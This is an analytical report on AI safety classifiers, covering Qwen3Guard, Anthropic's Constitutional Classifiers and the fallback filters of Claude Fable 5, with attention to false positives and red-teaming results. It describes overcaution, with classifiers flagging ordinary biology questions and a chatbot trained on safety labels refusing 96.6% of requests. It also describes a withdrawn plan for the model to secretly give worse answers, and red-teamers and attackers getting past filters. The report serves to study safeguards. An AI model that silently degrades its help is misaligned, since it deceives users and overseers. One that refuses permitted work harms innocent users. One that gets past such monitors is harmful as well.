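If the detector wrongly marks one harmless token in 10,000, independently of the others, a 500-token reply has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one such token, but only about a 0.0005% chance of containing two in a row. The rule's real benefit must be much smaller than this rough calculation suggests, because a misleading phrase usually covers several tokens, which makes errors cluster. The drawbacks are small, since the rule delays a flag by one token and causes a miss only if the detector never marks two neighbouring tokens.

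Requiring a longer run might not reduce detections much either. *PGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, describes a detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity. In versions that keep a memory of earlier tokens, about 93% of flagged samples had at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5. In versions that judge each token separately, only 60% to 69% did. The test didn't separate correct flags from wrong ones, so it can't show how many false alarms a longer run would prevent.

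The Qwen team also measured how quickly the streaming version flags harm. In nearly 86% of 813 replies, the first flag fell in the sentence that human readers had marked as the start of the harm. On 569 samples that included a model's less orderly written reasoning, the detector found the harm within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. *SentGuard* (2026) describes an alternative that classifies whole sentences. It caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences but also flagged 7.4% of safe replies.

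A chatbot can retry a flagged reply instead of ending it. In one experiment, the chatbot went back and tried again after each flag, up to five times. The share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. An innocent user whose conversation was flagged by mistake would usually still get an answer after a short delay.

### Tests by other teams

Ant Group, which makes a competing detector, tested both settings on harmless questions about mathematics, programming, science and general subjects. According to its *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the standard 8-billion-parameter model flagged 0.02% of prompts in the loose setting and 0.16% in the strict one. For replies, the rates were 0.06% and 0.27%. The strict setting raised several times as many false alarms, but they were still rare because few of these questions are close to the boundary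 between safe and unsafe.

*PGuard* reports much higher rates for the strict setting on harder material. The same model flagged 12.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts that sound alarming and 13.0% of the WildChat prompts, which the test counted as benign. As in the GradSafe experiment, some of the WildChat flags are probably correct. But if 13% of an innocent user's messages were flagged, between 13% and 50% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one flag, depending on how much the errors cluster in the same conversations.

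The strict setting flagged only 3.9% of the WildChat replies. This suggests using the loose setting for prompts and the strict one for replies. The chatbot would then receive more borderline requests, but the operator could still block harmful replies.

Both teams counted errors on individual messages or replies, so their results don't show how the settings compare over whole conversations. Mishra and colleagues also measured ROC-AUC on three-turn conversations, but ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the setting.

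The streaming version was less accurate about where harm began when it came late in a reply. Ant Group built a benchmark in which many replies begin with harmless text, such as background information or answers to innocent questions. On that benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model in the strict setting had a ROC-AUC of 0.868 for individual tokens, compared with 0.955 on an older benchmark, FineHarm. It was still good at telling harmful replies from safe ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.962.

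### One setting for every turn

The chosen setting applies to every message in a conversation and every category of harm. The model also names the category, so an operator could write separate rules for each one. An operator could also switch to the strict setting after the model labels a message unsafe, but this would make one false positive more likely to lead to another. The Qwen team didn't test either kind of rule.

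Ready-made software may offer less control. *qwen3 guard* documents a single "strict" option in Mozilla.ai's tool, which the operator turns on or off. The tool rejects content when it can't read the model's verdict, which adds false positives unrelated to what the user wrote. According to *qwen3 guard stream*, the tool uses the worst label on any token for the streaming version, so one stray token is enough to reject a reply unless the tool applies the two-token rule first.

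The Qwen team also found that training a chatbot only to produce outputs labelled safe can make it refuse far more often. They rewarded the chatbot for every output that Qwen3Guard labelled safe, and gave no reward for controversial or unsafe ones. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and 86.5% of replies were safe.

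## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block during the reply

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers can stop a reply partway, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard can, but they cover a much narrower kind of harm, which is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single miss there could be catastrophic, and almost every user is innocent. The first version, which Anthropic described in 2025, judged the user's input and the model's output separately. The January 2026 version judges each reply together with the conversation before it.

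### Separate classifiers for input and output

The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may and may not help with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write example conversations from these rules and trained the classifiers on those conversations. Adding examples of permitted chemistry, such as school experiments, improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers could then use a lower threshold without flagging more harmless queries.

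The first prototype of the classifiers, designed mainly to avoid misses, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. But none of the roughly 183 people who actively attacked it found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

For an improved version covering only chemical weapons, the researchers first limited false positives and then caught as many attacks as they could. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat queries, for example. The guarded model blocked 95% of the test attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. They could still miss harm split between the input and the output, because neither classifier processed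 both.

Rates for some users also differ greatly from the average of 0.38%. On 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of the easier questions in another test, MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of detection, so part of the problem seems to be that small models aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry.

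### Reading the reply in its conversation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It judges the prompt before the model answers and the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time using the earlier conversation as context. A reply that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful as an answer to a particular question. Context can also make a reply less worrying, as when a list of the symptoms of nerve gas exposure answers a doctor who asked how to treat them.

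The researchers gave the existing input classifier the reply to read as well, so they didn't have to train a new kind of classifier. The system used about 50% more compute than the older one because a larger model now had to read the outputs.

The exchange classifier appears to produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the older system. The researchers had set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on real traffic the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the older system. In red-teaming, where Anthropic pays people to attack a system, attackers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that reading the conversation reduces errors, since neither result comes from a controlled comparison on the same traffic.

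### Two stages with different thresholds

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier reads every exchange and lets the reply continue if it finds nothing suspicious. Otherwise, it passes the exchange to the large classifier, which decides whether to stop the reply.

An attack gets through if either classifier passes it, whereas a harmless reply is stopped only if both flag it. Let r₁ and f₁ be the small classifier's recall and false positive rate, and let r₂ and f₂ be the large classifier's rates on the exchanges it receives. Then

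recall of the system = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate of the system = f₁ × f₂.

Suppose the small classifier catches 99% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless exchanges. If the large one then catches 95% of the attacks and flags 0.5% of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system catches 94% of all attacks and stops 0.05% of all harmless exchanges.

The large classifier can correct the small one's false alarms, which then use only some computing time, but it can't correct the misses because it never receives those exchanges. The researchers therefore chose a threshold for the small classifier that would miss few attacks. It flagged the "vast majority" of attacks from internal red-teaming, though the paper gives no percentage, and sent about 10% of all traffic to the large classifier. They set the large classifier's threshold so that it would flag only 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. The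 two together can't exceed that rate on WildChat, since a reply stops only if the large classifier flags it.

The paper doesn't specify whether the 0.1% refers to exchanges or to whole conversations. The figure is also a flag rate rather than a false positive rate, because WildChat contains some real attempts to get round safeguards.

With newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of that compute because it read everything.

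### A probe that judges every token

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While Claude writes a reply, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score z, called a logit. The formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

turns the logit into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, −4 means about 1.8% and 4 means about 98.2%. Claude has already processed the conversation in order to write its reply, so the activations at each token also reflect the earlier turns.

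The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses these activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as a classifier would take about 8 billion.

But the probe, like Qwen3Guard's streaming version, can raise a false alarm at any token, and Sharma and colleagues found that replies on Claude.ai averaged 607 tokens in a sample of real traffic.

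When a streaming classifier wrongly flags a reply, the user loses the rest of it, even though the next sentence might have shown that the reply was harmless. A classifier that waits for the complete reply can use that later evidence, but it makes the user wait.

The researchers reduced isolated errors by averaging the logit over 16 consecutive tokens during training. If the probe gives 15 harmless tokens a logit of −6 and wrongly gives a sixteenth a logit of 20, that token alone looks almost certainly harmful. The average logit is about −4.4, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 1.2%.

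Averaging also delays detection. If harmful text follows a harmless passage and the logits change from −6 to 4, the average over a 16-token window stays below zero until the tenth harmful token. In the researchers' tests, windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. In use, the probe instead keeps an exponential moving average, which gives each new logit a fixed weight and gradually reduces the weight of older ones. This requires storing only one number rather than the last 16 logits.

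### Learning from a label for the whole exchange

The training data labels each exchange as harmful or harmless but doesn't mark where the harm begins. Suppose exchanges A and B start with the same harmless opening, but only A becomes harmful. The opening is then labelled harmful in A and harmless in B. If every token counts equally, the probe minimizes its training error on the opening by giving it a 50% probability of harm. This would cause a serious false positive problem in use, because many ordinary conversations begin the same way.

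Mishra and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in CRA-Net by giving later turns more weight. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight to the tokens that the probe itself considers harmful. If z_t is the averaged logit at token t, its weight is

w_t = e^(z_t / τ) / Σ e^(z_s / τ),

where the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the researchers used τ = 1. For each token, they calculate the usual training penalty, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong, and multiply it by the weight. This is the softmax-weighted loss.

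Suppose exchange A has 50 opening tokens with a logit of −4 and 50 harmful tokens with a logit of 4. Because A is labelled harmful as a whole, the probe's low scores for the opening count as errors. But the opening has only about 0.03% of the total weight, so these errors barely matter, and the probe can keep scoring the opening low.

Suppose exchange B has 100 harmless tokens, and the probe correctly gives 99 of them a logit of −4 but wrongly gives one a logit of 4. That one token gets about 97% of the weight, which makes the training penalty for the exchange about 67 times what it would be if all tokens counted equally. Training therefore penalizes one confident false alarm almost as heavily as a reply full of them, which is appropriate because either would stop the reply.

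The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. When the probe used activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the large separate classifier. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

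The weighted loss rewards the probe for finding harm somewhere in an exchange, but not for finding it early. The test doesn't measure timing either, since it counts an attack as stopped if the classifier flags any part of the reply, even after the model has written the harmful part. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether the 2025 system flagged harmful replies too late. Among 10,000 replies to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 of the replies it cut off (about 1.2% of the total) already contained harmful information. Even a short delay can matter. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 tokens after a flag, and one attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers discovered the error.

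The tests also included no exchange longer than 20,000 tokens. Sharma and colleagues found an average input of 19,323 tokens on Claude.ai, so some real conversations, probably many, are longer than any in the tests.

### Combining the two scores

In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both logits:

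z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system stops a reply when the final score reaches 0. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is −0.6 and the reply continues. If the probe gives 6 instead, the final score is 1.05 and the reply stops, even though the classifier's score still indicates that it is harmless. So neither score always overrides the other. But if the probe's score is too low for escalation, the classifier doesn't run and can't stop the reply.

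Combining the probe's score with the separate classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks than two separate classifiers did, so each has a better chance of catching an attack the other misses. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores using the same attacks they measured the results on, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

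Kramár and colleagues likewise found that probes complement separate classifiers when detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their study covers only inputs, so it doesn't test whether a probe can stop a reply at the right moment. They also warn that both probes and language-model classifiers still have trouble with text that differs from their training data.

### How the four systems compare

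Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to their own implementation of the older system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities and attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Queries refused in real traffic |
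|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The production system adds the least computation. Anthropic puts the increase at roughly 1% for its model Claude Opus 4 in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an article for general readers.

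The evidence that the production system is also the hardest to break is much weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the pair of exchange classifiers, attackers would find an average of about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even the single exchange classifier's advantage over the older system could be luck. At the older system's rate, attackers would have about a 21% chance of finding two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts.

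Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If all four were equally hard to break, there would be about a 4.5% chance of finding 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities in the older system. This suggests an improvement over the 2025 design but doesn't show how the newer systems rank against each other. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, although one skilled attacker may make thousands.

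The test conditions also differed for the two systems with more than one stage. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers practice questions with marking guides, and changed the rewards to favour universal attacks. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the raw figures probably understate the improvement.

The time needed to find a vulnerability doesn't show clearly which system is harder to break. The only one found in the production system took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is the longest time to a first vulnerability among the four systems. But a system with five known vulnerabilities had five chances for one to be found unusually quickly. The average for the pair of exchange classifiers was 33 hours.

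No red-teamer found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Earlier participants in the same bounty programme had not found an attack that got fully detailed answers to every question past the pair of exchange classifiers. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for those classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. The production system may have similar weaknesses that the programme didn't reveal.

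### Why some misses are acceptable

One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts does not measure the classifier's miss rate. An attacker who got answers to five of the eight questions would not count as having found a serious vulnerability, even though the classifier would have missed harm at least five times.

Anthropic's researchers accept this because they are mainly trying to prevent universal jailbreaks. They argue that somebody without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so a few leaked answers would be of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume a 95% chance of completing each step with detailed help and 50% with partial help. Their most successful red-teamer's results suggested detailed help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest, which gives an average of

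0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77% per step.

Over 50 steps, this protection makes completing every step about 36,000 times less likely than with an unguarded model. The paper reports a reduction of about 100,000 times from repeated simulations.

The result depends heavily on assuming that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody can recover from a failure. Sharma and colleagues admit that real users could correct some errors by asking further questions. A persistent user would therefore get more out of the leaked answers than the model predicts. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that a single answer is enough to enable.

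### What the 0.05% measures

The production figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. If each escalation is one query, about one in 110 led to a flag. If the probe had been able to stop replies at its own threshold, it would have blocked about 110 times as many users.

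Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. But Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries in its article, and a United Nations University blog reports it as a false positive rate. Calculating a false positive rate would require checking which of the flagged queries were harmless, and the paper reports no such check.

The difference between the flag rate and the false positive rate has little effect on the estimate of how many innocent users the system blocks. If harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it may be lower. The difference matters far more for precision, the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the system catches 90% of harmful queries and flags 0.05% of all queries. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, about 18% of the flags are correct. If one in 100,000 is harmful,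 fewer than 2% are.

The production system refuses 0.050% of queries, compared with 0.036% for the pair of exchange classifiers, a difference of about 140 queries per million. The paper doesn't explain why. The probe flags scientific requests at a higher rate, which may contribute. The two systems also handled traffic at different times, so the mix of queries may have changed.

The rate will be much higher than average for some users. If 1% of queries were about biology or chemistry and all the flags fell on them, the system would flag 5% of those queries. Anthropic published a breakdown by subject for the 2025 system but hasn't done so for the production system. The 0.05% rate is per query, so the chance of at least one flag is higher over a long conversation.

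### Two refusal rates for the older system

Sharma and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the comparison table gives 0.073%. The 0.38% is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 0.55%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The two papers describe different systems and measurements. The 0.38% is the rate of additional refusals in a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, with classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the rate of refused queries with a later implementation that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the caption of the detailed comparison, it comes from that system's first week in use.

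On its own, covering more kinds of weapon should have raised the rate. In a separate test in 2025, improved classifiers for all four kinds refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The most likely reason for the drop is that the researchers set the later implementation's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the 2025 limits allowed up to 0.5% extra false positives on multi-turn queries and 5% on single-turn ones. Counting queries instead of conversations may also have lowered the rate.

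When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it claimed to have cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May. A tenfold cut from 0.38% gives 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is 0.037%. Both are very close to the rates for the exchange classifiers, so Anthropic was probably using those figures, which again are flag rates.

The claimed progress depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's article describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% measured on real traffic for the later implementation, the production system's drop is about 32%.

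### What happens after a flag

Harmless material that resembles disguised text is a common source of false positives. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that encoded data and the long identifiers programmers use to label versions of their code can trigger the filters, as can very complicated instructions and questions about biology. Some of these flags follow from a deliberate choice. The rules for the 2025 classifiers treated any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher as harmful, whatever the message, so flagging someone who did this while designing a puzzle would count as correct.

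A classifier that reads the whole exchange can take into account a user's explanation of why the material is there. But because it reads earlier turns, a false positive can also affect later requests. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* explains that an application must remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. Otherwise, further requests will also be refused. If the application can only clear the conversation, an innocent user may lose an hour's work because of one mistaken flag.

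The developer guide also recommends sending a refused request to a different Claude model, since the same model will usually refuse it again. With Sonnet 4.5, users could continue an interrupted conversation with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less dangerous if misused. A false positive then does less harm, because an innocent user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. Claude Fable 5, whose filters cover more subjects, also relies on switching models after a flag.

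## Claude Fable 5, where a flag changes the model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with extra safety classifiers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. With this fallback, Anthropic deliberately accepted a large number of false positives.

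### A wide safety margin

The launch filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it). Anthropic says it made them broad because the same question can come from a defender or an attacker, and because criminals who could profit from the model would try hard to get past the filters.

Anthropic calls this approach a safety margin in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifiers flag any request that doesn't look clearly safe, even if it is probably harmless. Like a low threshold, this reduces misses. It also limits the damage from small failures, because someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only the probably harmless material in the margin. Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model, and in biology it covered almost the whole subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving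 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The cybersecurity filter consists of a probe and a separate classifier, like the production version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test in which the model must turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The flag came after 27 turns on average, counting each step the model took as a turn. According to the launch post, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, so the steps before the flag were probably preparation.

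In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete each short hacking task and could rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests it receives, but the 57% result shows it can complete some simpler ones. Opus 4.8 falls much further behind Mythos 5 on difficult attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

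The filter also misses some attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get single questions past it within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a longer attack, though not reliably a whole one.

### Fewer than one session in twenty

In its launch post, Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, which confirms the widely reported figure. But it doesn't define a session, which could be a short chat or several hours of programming with hundreds of requests.

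The production Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. Flagging 5% of sessions would be 100 times that rate if every session were a single request. If each session had 20 requests and the flags were independent, it would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, or about five times the older rate. The new filters cover far more subjects, so the rate should be higher.

The figure is an average flag rate, so it is a poor guide to particular kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The system card reports a fallback in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line work.

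The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API, the interface for developers. Anthropic ran this test with model switching on, so a request that Opus 4.8 answered presumably didn't count as a refusal. If so, the 0.01% doesn't measure how often innocent users lose access to Fable 5.

### What lasts after a flag

Anthropic's own apps notify the user that the model has changed, and the chat stays on Opus until the user selects Fable 5 again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the chat may then switch back, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Editing the message often helps. But the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so the cause may be something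 the user didn't type.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the chat until they edit the message or send it to another model.

In software that developers build on Fable 5, however, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). As with the Constitutional Classifiers, sending the same request again produces another refusal. If the developer uses Anthropic's automatic fallback, later turns go straight to Opus 4.8. When several AI agents work on one job, only the flagged agent switches, so one false positive doesn't downgrade the whole job.

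Suppose a student has a 30-turn chat about biology. The filter wrongly flags the third message and wouldn't flag any of the others. The table shows which model answers each of the 30 messages under different rules.

| What happens after the flag | Fable 5 answers | Opus answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus answers the flagged message only (not Anthropic's rule) | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| The chat stays on Opus, the default in Anthropic's apps | 2 | 28 | 0 |
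| The student keeps returning to Fable 5, but the old message triggers the filter every time | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| The student edits the third message and Fable 5 accepts it | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A developer's app has no fallback and keeps the third message in the history | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Under the default, one mistaken flag affects 28 turns. The default does little to stop an attacker, who can switch back or open a new chat. It does spare users repeated flags when the old message would trigger the filter again. But if the message would pass a second check, the student loses 27 answers from Fable 5 for no benefit, unless they think to switch back.

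A flag could also affect the user's other chats. If it kept the student on Opus for nine more chats of the same length, that one mistake would affect 298 turns. The Fable 5 help page mentions no such penalty. But at launch Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Eligible business customers can use the later Fable 5.1 without this retention, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

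Anthropic does use account information for some newer models. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but doesn't list the signals. A long record of ordinary use could help an innocent user. But if earlier flags also count, a biologist with several false positives would be more likely to get another.

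### Protein, caterpillars and mitochondria

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model. The question soon no longer triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In July, users posted screenshots of flagged questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, mitochondria, and unsolved problems in cancer research. NDTV Profit (2026) describes these as refusals, although the user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer with the notice.

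A small self-published test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a rough idea of how common such flags were, which screenshots can't show. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and sent each one separately.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
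| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The filter blocked all 15 school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, so the true block rate for questions of this kind was probably above 80%. The test's author concludes that the filter was stricter on school biology than on virology, but a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The results do show that the filter often failed to separate ordinary coursework from sensitive research.

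The giraffe question was harmless, but the flag was arguably correct under Anthropic's rule at launch, because the classifier was supposed to catch nearly all biology. Better training on the same rule wouldn't have prevented the flag, so Anthropic had to change the rule.

### Worse answers without a warning

Anthropic also wanted to keep Fable 5 from helping rivals build frontier AI models, for example by designing systems that train one model on many chips at once. Anthropic said it worried that other developers would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, without comparable safeguards. It first planned to let Fable 5 answer such requests but make the answers worse without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it would do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and making small changes to the model's parameters.

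Anthropic described the plan in the system card it published at launch, which caused an immediate outcry. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". Late the next evening, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

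In his review of the release, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others develop frontier models, but he calls the original plan to limit that help secretly a serious mistake.

One argument for hiding the flag is that a rival who doesn't know a request was flagged won't know to rephrase it, and may waste weeks on bad advice. But Anthropic had announced the plan, so any serious rival could have checked Fable 5's answers against another model's.

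False positives would have done much more harm than with a visible switch. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the idea being tested, and would have had no reason to edit the message, change models or complain. Anthropic would then have lost the reports it uses to correct its classifiers. Academics measuring model capabilities would also have unknowingly published results for a deliberately weakened model. These problems don't depend on how rare the flags are, since no user could rule out having been flagged.

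The switch to Opus isn't always visible either. A user of Cursor, a programming tool made by another company, asked how to tell when Fable 5 had fallen back, and the reply in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back* was that there is no separate indicator. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that once a conversation has switched, later replies aren't marked. The software has to check the usage record to find out which model answered, and developers have to decide whether to show that to the user.

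### What a fallback costs

Anthropic mainly argues that missing a serious attack could be catastrophic, while an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal. Under the cost rule, if an answer from Opus harms an innocent user a tenth as much as a refusal would, the threshold can be about a tenth as high.

That comparison is for one reply, but in the student's chat the default replaces 28 answers from Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8. If the alternative were a single refusal after which Fable 5 carried on, switching would be better only if each switched answer did the student less than 1/28 (3.6%) of the harm of a refusal. That is likely for a question about protein, because Opus 4.8 can answer it about as well. If the alternative is a refusal at every later turn, as in the app without a fallback, switching is clearly better.

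The loss is larger for people doing difficult work. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a test of biology problems, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to the system card. A researcher switched to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose about an eighth of the correct solutions. The critics are right that broad filters hold back research, and the users these filters affect most are often the ones who would gain most from the stronger model.

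The effect also depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5, which stayed on Opus for the rest of the trial after a flag, scored 84.3%, so it kept only 1.6 points of Mythos's 5.3-point lead over Opus. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the test has just 89 different tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests programming on real software projects, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, so the filters had almost no effect.

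After a flag, users can edit the message, return to Fable 5 or report a mistake through a feedback button. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the filters, but the help page doesn't describe any way for users to have their own flags reviewed.

A false positive can also cost money. In June, developers paid nothing for a request that the filter blocked before Fable 5 had written anything. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier AI development. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks and that these categories have its lowest false positive rates. A customer whose harmless request is blocked in one of these categories now pays for both that request and the answer from Opus, but receives a credit for part of the cost of switching.

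### Stricter in July, narrower from August

The filters first became stricter. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its announcement gives no figure for this increase.

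By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented little harm, because every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The classifier produced more false positives for programmers while blocking something an attacker could easily get elsewhere.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. The fallback model was by then the newer Opus 5, which also made the remaining false positives less of a problem.

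The 85% figure includes all fallbacks, even correct ones, so it doesn't measure the drop in the false positive rate. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more misses.

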